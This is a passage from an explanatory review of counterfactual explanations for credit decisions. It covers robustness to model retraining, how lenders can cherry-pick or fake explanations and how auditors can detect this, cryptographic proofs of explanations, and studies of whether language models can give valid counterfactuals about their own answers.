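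They instead draw n random models from the uncertainty set and accept the counterfactual if all of them give it the desired outcome. If the share of models in the set that do so were below R, the chance of passing this test would be less than Rⁿ, which is about 0.1% for R = 0.995 and n = 1,378. If the test is run only once, passing it therefore gives 99.9% confidence that at most 0.5% of the models in the set would fail to give that outcome. Their algorithm for finding the largest safe δ repeats the test at many values of δ, so its overall risk of error is somewhat higher than the paper states.

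The table compares counterfactuals from the exact check with those from sampling, with 50 for each dataset. All the counterfactuals from the exact check survived retraining, and the last column shows how many from sampling did.

| Dataset | δ in the guarantee | Largest actual change | Cost, exact check | Cost, sampling | Survived, sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.212 | 0.077 | 100% |
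| no2 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.059 | 0.042 | 100% |
| Small business loans | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.018 | 0.009 | 100% |
| Credit | 0.05 | 1.28 | 0.031 | 0.028 | 94% |

Sampling reduced the cost by 10% to 64%, and only three people's counterfactuals failed. But retraining changed the weights by more than δ on every dataset, so neither guarantee applied to the retrained networks. The other counterfactuals remained valid because the networks' decisions had changed less than their weights.

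The size of a change in the weights is a poor guide to its effect on the model's decisions. Doubling every number in the loan model gives 6a + 8b − 20, which makes the same decisions even though the constant has changed by 10. If the lender divided every number by 100, a δ of 0.1 could reverse almost any decision.

### Agreement between retrained models

*A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (Kostrzewa, Zieba and Stefanowski, 2026) avoids this problem by using retrained models to represent model changes. The method trains 40 models on random resamples of the data and averages the probabilities these models give to the desired decision. A generative model then learns which records are typical at each level of this average. To find a counterfactual, the method looks for a nearby record that is typical of a level at or above a threshold γ. The user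 can change γ without retraining anything.

The tests used 30 further models, each trained on a resample of data that the first 40 had not used. For neural networks on HELOC, counterfactuals from a similar method with no protection stayed valid on 65% of these models, at an average l1 distance of 1.79 from the original input. With γ = 0.7, the share was 93% and the distance 2.20. With γ = 0.9, the share rose to 98%, but the distance was 3.25, 81% more than without protection. The distance grew even more for logistic regression on a diabetes dataset, where γ = 0.7 raised the share from 39% to 96% but made the changes 2.5 times as large.

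These are good results, but the method gives no formal guarantee. Kostrzewa and colleagues describe γ as the minimum share of models that agree, but it is the minimum for their average probability. The average can be 0.7 when 60% of the models give a probability of 0.9 and the other 40% give 0.4 and so predict a refusal. The search also never runs the 40 models on the record it returns, so it depends on the generative model having learned the levels correctly. If the real model changes in a way that the 40 models don't represent, the protection may fail.

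### Retraining by a dishonest owner

A dishonest lender can still refuse an applicant whose counterfactual stays valid after retraining. The interval guarantee covers every model within δ of the original, but nothing makes the lender stay within δ. In the loan model, an applicant who follows the safer advice reaches (1, 1.85), but the lender can refuse her by changing the constant from −10 to −10.5. A binding promise to approve her at (1, 1.85) would protect her better than any calculation about the model's weights.

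Sampling is weaker still against deliberate changes, because random changes mostly cancel out. In a linear model with 1,000 features, all equal to 1 for one applicant, changing every weight by up to δ can lower her score by as much as 1,000δ, but 99.5% of random changes lower it by less than about 47δ. A counterfactual with a score of 100δ would almost certainly pass the sampling test, yet a lender could refuse her by lowering each weight by just over a tenth of δ. The consensus method likewise protects only against honest retraining on similar data.

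An exact search protects an auditor from the steering that Slack and colleagues demonstrated, provided the auditor has the model the lender actually uses. Applicants usually have neither the model nor its training data, and Jiang and colleagues say their method needs full access to both and is mainly for developers.

### Whether model robustness makes the guarantees cheaper

A robust model can reduce the extra change an applicant must make to guarantee approval despite errors in execution, but it can't eliminate it. If the model must approve every point within ε of the counterfactual, it must approve the point ε back towards the applicant. The counterfactual is therefore at least ε further away than her margin, which is her distance from the decision boundary. This holds for any model if errors and changes are measured with the same distance, and the margin is usually larger under a robust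 model to begin with.

With a fragile model, the guarantee can add much more than ε to the required change. Suppose a model with one feature approves values between 0.1 and 0.12, and everything from 3 upwards. The closest counterfactual for someone at 0 is 0.1. If she might miss by ε = 0.05, she could land outside the narrow range, so she has to aim for 3.05. With a more robust model that refuses everything below 3, she would also have to aim for 3.05. The guarantee adds 2.95 to the required change in the first model and only 0.05 in the second, but the total is the same.

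For changes to the model, the answer depends on how far retraining moves the weights. Adversarial training tends to shrink the weights of a linear model. If it halved every number in the loan model, a guarantee with δ = 0.1 would require the applicant to save 0.95 more instead of 0.85. If retraining also moves the smaller weights only half as far, the lender can halve δ, and the required increase returns to 0.85.

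Krishna and colleagues found that recourse requires larger changes to the input on adversarially trained models. This is the closest evidence because one of the methods they tested, ROAR, is designed to find recourse that survives model changes. But ROAR gives no guarantee for neural networks, so the result doesn't show how large a change guaranteed recourse would require on a robust one. Jiang and colleagues suggest training models so that an ordinary gradient search finds counterfactuals that survive model changes, but they leave this to future work.

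## Whether an outsider can check an explanation

A refused applicant can't run an exact search herself. She usually has only one decision and one explanation, both from the lender. She may have no way to find out if the explanation is false, and even if it is true, the lender may have picked it to hide something.

### Choosing among true explanations

Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, imagine a lender that refuses a loan to a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000. The lender finds five altered versions of her record that its model would approve. One changes her gender to male and her income to €28,000. Another keeps her gender but gives her a permanent job, raises her income to €26,000 and makes her a year older. If the lender's rule is to show the counterfactual with the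 fewest changes, it should show the one that changes her gender.

They call the set of explanations that the lender's models and methods can produce for a person the admissible explanation space. A utility function ranks these explanations, for example by the number of changes each one requires. The lender cherry-picks if it shows any explanation other than the top-ranked one.

A lender can hide this by choosing the utility function after it has seen the list. If it ranks records by straight-line distance on rescaled features, the record with the permanent job is 1.025 away and the record with the changed gender is 1.044 away, so the lender's preferred explanation ranks first. The lender can also manipulate the rescaling, because the example scales each feature by its range within the list. If the list also included a record with an income of €45,000, the distances would be 1.021 and 1.011,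 and the record with the changed gender would rank first.

The definition leaves some doubt about which ranking counts. If a lender secretly ranks explanations by whether they avoid mentioning gender and shows the top one, it isn't cherry-picking under that ranking. It is cherry-picking only under a ranking it announced or should have used. The definition therefore works best when someone fixes the ranking before the lender sees any explanations.

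### What an auditor can detect

Hinns and colleagues tested how much an auditor could detect with different levels of access. With full access, the auditor has the stated model, method, random seeds and utility function, and can rerun everything. In their example, a lender uses a version of DiCE to explain a model trained on the Adult income data. This version swaps in random values from other people's records until the decision changes. The lender runs it with ten seeds per person and avoids showing any explanation that changes sex, relationship or marital status.

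If the lender claims to have picked the closest counterfactual, the auditor finds closer ones that the lender withheld. If the lender claims to have picked the one with the fewest changes, many explanations tie, and checking the first ten people reveals no contradiction. Among the first 100 people, eight explanations contradict the claim. At that rate, a random sample of ten people would miss the cherry-picking 43% of the time, but a sample of 50 would miss it less than 2% of the time. A larger audit would probably have caught this lender, but probably not a lender that chose its stated rule more carefully.

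With partial access, the auditor may not know the seeds. Hinns and colleagues varied the seeds of the model and the explainer, and ran each version with and without a ban on changing sensitive features. In 25 of 100 pairs of runs, the explanations under the ban changed fewer features on average than those without it. If the ban had no effect, this should happen in about half the pairs, so the ban does have a measurable effect. But an auditor sees only one set of explanations, and a set produced under the ban can easily look like one produced without it. The ban can even make the explanations look better, because it leaves a random search fewer useless changes to try.

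An auditor who has only the explanations can rarely prove anything. One exception is when a lender claims to use a simple model. Suppose the lender explains to a woman that she would be approved with an income above €50,000, and to a man that he would be approved with an income below €50,000. No linear model of income and gender can produce both explanations, because extra income must push everyone's score in the same direction.

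### Fixing the procedure in advance

Hinns and colleagues conclude that rules about how lenders produce explanations would work better than attempts to detect cherry-picking afterwards. They want providers to publish every setting, including the seeds and the amount of computation, and policy to constrain the choice of seeds. They also suggest that sectors such as banking agree on standard methods, utility functions and limits on what may change.

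Rerunning a published procedure shows that it could have produced the explanation, but not that the lender tried no other procedures before publishing this one. An exact search would give the lender less freedom to choose the explanation because it needs no seed. Once the model, the distance and the permitted changes are fixed, the lender can choose only among equally close counterfactuals.

The standard can also hide discrimination. If it rules out changes to gender, as recourse requires, no explanation will show that gender mattered. An auditor would need a second search in which protected features can change.

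### A false reason that fits one decision

A lender can also give a reason that is not its real one. Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, compare such a lender to a club bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but blames their shoes. In their attack, the lender makes a discriminatory decision, then finds a second model that ignores the protected features but reaches the same decision about the applicant. It uses this second model to explain the decision.

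Suppose a lender requires an income of 2 from women but only 1 from men, and refuses a woman with an income of 1.5. The rule "refuse anyone with an income below 2" gives the same decision without mentioning gender. The woman can check that her income is below 2 and that the lender refused her, so everything she can see fits the false rule. Such rules are easy to find, because half of all rules that ignore gender would refuse her. Each of these rules has an opposite that reverses all its decisions, and exactly one of the two refuses her.

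If the lender gives her a counterfactual instead, it doesn't need to lie, since an income of 2 would have got her the loan.

A man with an income of 1.5 who gets the loan exposes the lender. Le Merrer and Trédan call two people an incoherent pair if they have the same legitimate features but receive different decisions. They prove that a model has an incoherent pair exactly when its decisions depend on the protected features, so someone who could test every possible input would always find a pair if the model had one.

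To see how hard this is in practice, they trained 30 small neural networks on German Credit and replaced people's protected features with those of other people in the data. The table shows how often this changed the decision, and how many pairs an auditor would have to test for a 99% chance of finding at least one incoherent pair.

| Features replaced | Decisions changed | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
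| Sex and marital status | 0.27% | 1,704 |
| Age | 1.40% | 327 |
| Employment | 1.86% | 246 |
| Foreign worker status | 2.27% | 201 |
| All four | 4.25% | 107 |

The paper gives higher numbers, from 160 to 2,555 pairs, but these are for a 99.9% chance. A regulator could send a few hundred queries, though an applicant could not. An auditor would probably need fewer if they started with people who have small margins. The provider can make the search harder by limiting how many queries anyone may send.

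Le Merrer and Trédan suggest that users pool their decisions and explanations, but real people rarely have the same legitimate features. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (2024) identifies a related obstacle for explanations that describe the model only near one person. When records have many features, the small region an explanation covers rarely includes anyone else, so other people's decisions can't confirm or refute the explanation. An auditor who has only decisions and explanations therefore can't tell how accurate the explanations are.

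### Explanations between opponents

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that the problem is asking one side of a dispute to explain itself. A developer debugging a model wants the most informative explanation available, but a lender that expects a discrimination claim wants one that nobody can contest. The lender has many to choose from, since the researchers found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person in the German Credit dataset.

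The lender can also choose the model. In one test, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for a model built from decision trees also worked for a logistic regression. On a breast cancer dataset, a linear model had many counterfactuals that changed a single feature, while a random forest with a similar error rate had none. A lender could therefore pick whichever accurate model gives more convenient explanations, and an examiner would struggle to show that the choice was improper.

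Bordt and colleagues then argue that checking the explanations is pointless. Checking them requires querying the model, and an examiner who can do that can test it for discrimination directly, for example by comparing approval rates between groups. In their words, "once we have querying access, the explanations are useless." They also argue that seeing the code and training data wouldn't settle which explanation is correct, because a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision.

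Bordt and colleagues' argument is persuasive for an examiner looking for discrimination, who can identify an incoherent pair of decisions without an explanation. It is less persuasive for an applicant who wants a loan. A counterfactual is a definite claim that the model would approve her with a certain income, and it can be true and useful even if the lender picked it from 100 others for selfish reasons. The lender may also want her to become a good borrower. The argument therefore counts more against using explanations as evidence of fair treatment than against using them as advice.

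*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) also separates recourse from contesting, which means demanding that the lender revoke a past decision. Huang and Grote doubt that ordinary counterfactuals help much with contesting, especially when a data error caused the decision. If the lender has recorded the wrong income, for instance, advice to save more won't reveal the mistake.

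Huang and Grote propose letting people test a limited number of counterfactuals of their own. The woman with an income of 1.5 could ask what the model would decide for a man with the same record, and that single query would expose the double standard. If the answer were still a refusal, she would learn only that changing her gender alone makes no difference. Limiting the number of queries would also make it harder to hunt for loopholes such as invented pets. But the proposal works only if the lender answers her queries with the model that refused her.

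### Proofs about a hidden model

*ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) responds to Bordt and colleagues with a cryptographic system that lets a lender prove where an explanation came from without revealing its model. The lender first publishes a commitment, a short string that reveals nothing about the model's weights but that no other weights could match. With each decision, it sends the applicant the explanation and a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces her, without revealing the weights, that the lender computed the explanation correctly using the committed model.

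The system uses LIME, which a lender could normally rerun with new random variants of the applicant's record until it liked the result. To prevent this, the applicant and the lender each contribute a random number, and the two numbers together determine the variants. The proof covers the model's output for every variant. It also checks that the lender's fitted model is close enough to the best one, instead of repeating LIME's fitting step, which would be slow.

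Yadav and colleagues tested this on three income and credit datasets, with 300 variants per explanation. For neural networks, producing a proof took at most about 1.5 minutes on a server with 64 processors, although the team did not deliberately spread the work across the processors. The applicant could check the proof in 0.12 seconds, and the proof was no larger than 13 kilobytes. These times are practical for a loan decision, but the networks had only two layers of 16 units. The system also has to round the weights, which lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

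A variant called BorderLIME first steps away from the applicant's record in a few random directions to find a nearby record with a different decision, then explains the model there. Proofs for this version took 4.85 minutes, compared with 1.17 for ordinary LIME. The search is a crude way of finding a counterfactual, which suggests that the approach could extend to counterfactual explanations. Proving that a counterfactual is valid should take little computation, since it requires the model's output for only one more record, but it would be much harder to prove that no closer one exists.

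The proofs prevent a lender from using one model for decisions and another for explanations, so they would stop the attack that Le Merrer and Trédan describe. They also make it possible to enforce a procedure fixed in advance. But the lender can still try many models and settings before it commits. As Yadav and colleagues acknowledge, the system also can't stop a lender from training its model so that the explanations look innocent. The models that Slack and colleagues built to fool LIME would pass, because the lender would be running LIME correctly on the model it actually uses for decisions. Ruling this out would require a proof of how the lender trained the model.

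### Language models that explain themselves

A person who gets a decision from a language model can ask it what edit to the input would have changed its answer. This requires no separate explainer. The reply may be wrong, but anyone with access to the model can test it by submitting the edited input in a new conversation.

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested seven models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1. The models predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a house cost more than $1.5 million, and whether a patient had heart disease. Each task had only two to four features and fewer than 2,000 possible inputs, so the researchers could record a model's answer to every input and find the true closest counterfactual.

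When simply asked for a counterfactual, the models usually gave a valid one that changed far too much. All of o3's counterfactuals were valid, but on the house prices they went further than necessary by 42% of the greatest possible distance. When asked what would make a house worth more than $1.5 million, o3 chose the largest available value for every feature in 46% of cases, which is a correct answer but gives almost no information about where its threshold lies.

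When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the models often changed too little. On the income task, average validity fell from 97% to 36%. Across all models and tasks, the models found a closest counterfactual 15% of the time, compared with 3% without that instruction.

Mayne and colleagues ruled out some simple causes of these failures. The o3 model could measure distance, since it picked the nearest of four records in all 1,000 trials. Inconsistent answers didn't explain the failures either. When the researchers reworded the income question in 50 ways for a Llama model, 91% of its failed counterfactuals failed every time. A more likely cause is that the models don't predict their own behaviour. In 30 samples of its written reasoning, a DeepSeek model never explicitly tried to predict its own answers, and it often wrote as if some other system made the decision.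 Telling it to make that prediction raised validity only from 21% to 23%.

*Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) tested seven open models on longer texts. It also tested whether a model judges the edited text differently when it can still see its first answer and the request for a counterfactual. The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B. The last column is the average size of the valid edits, as a share of the text's length.

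| Task | Valid in a new conversation | Valid with the earlier exchange in view | Size of edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions about people | 90% | 77% | 30% |
| Income from census records | 67% | 99% | 9% |
| Financial news posts | 88% | 71% | 48% |
| Film reviews | 94% | 86% | 42% |
| Relations between sentences | 87% | 69% | 38% |
| School mathematics | 13% | 61% | 5% |

In the mathematics task, the model had to change a problem so that its answer became a given number. In one case, a Llama model changed a problem about a box of sweets, with 25 as the target. The correct answer to the new problem was 22, and the model got 26 when it solved the problem afresh. All seven models reached the target more often when the earlier exchange was still in the context, probably because that exchange included the target answer. Testing a model in the same conversation can therefore overstate how well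 it predicts its own answers.

Larger models may do better. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) compared ten Llama and Qwen models on film reviews and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. They call the share of edits that change the model's answer "faithfulness", although it measures validity. On film reviews, this share rose from 4% for the smallest Llama model to 89% for the largest. Across all the tests, it rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size.

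Much of that rise comes from the smallest models, which could barely do the task. On film reviews, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model did about as well as the 70-billion-parameter one. This may be why Mayne and colleagues, whose smallest model had 27 billion parameters, saw no clear link between a model's general ability and its counterfactuals. Kalyvas and colleagues also didn't know the smallest edit that would have worked, so they couldn't tell how far the models overshot. All three papers tested models from 2025 or earlier, and 2026 models may do better.

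Kalyvas and colleagues also asked the models to name the words behind their answer before editing them. The edits usually became smaller and overlapped more with the words people had marked as important, but they didn't change the model's answer more reliably. An explanation can therefore look more sensible to a reader without being more accurate.

A user can find a better counterfactual by testing inputs on the model, without relying on the model to predict its own answers. If the model's explanation is that a house would need five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet to cost more than $1.5 million, the user can submit descriptions of smaller and smaller houses until the answer changes back. This finds a closer counterfactual, but proving that it is the closest requires testing every nearer input, and there are far too many of these when the input is a page of text.
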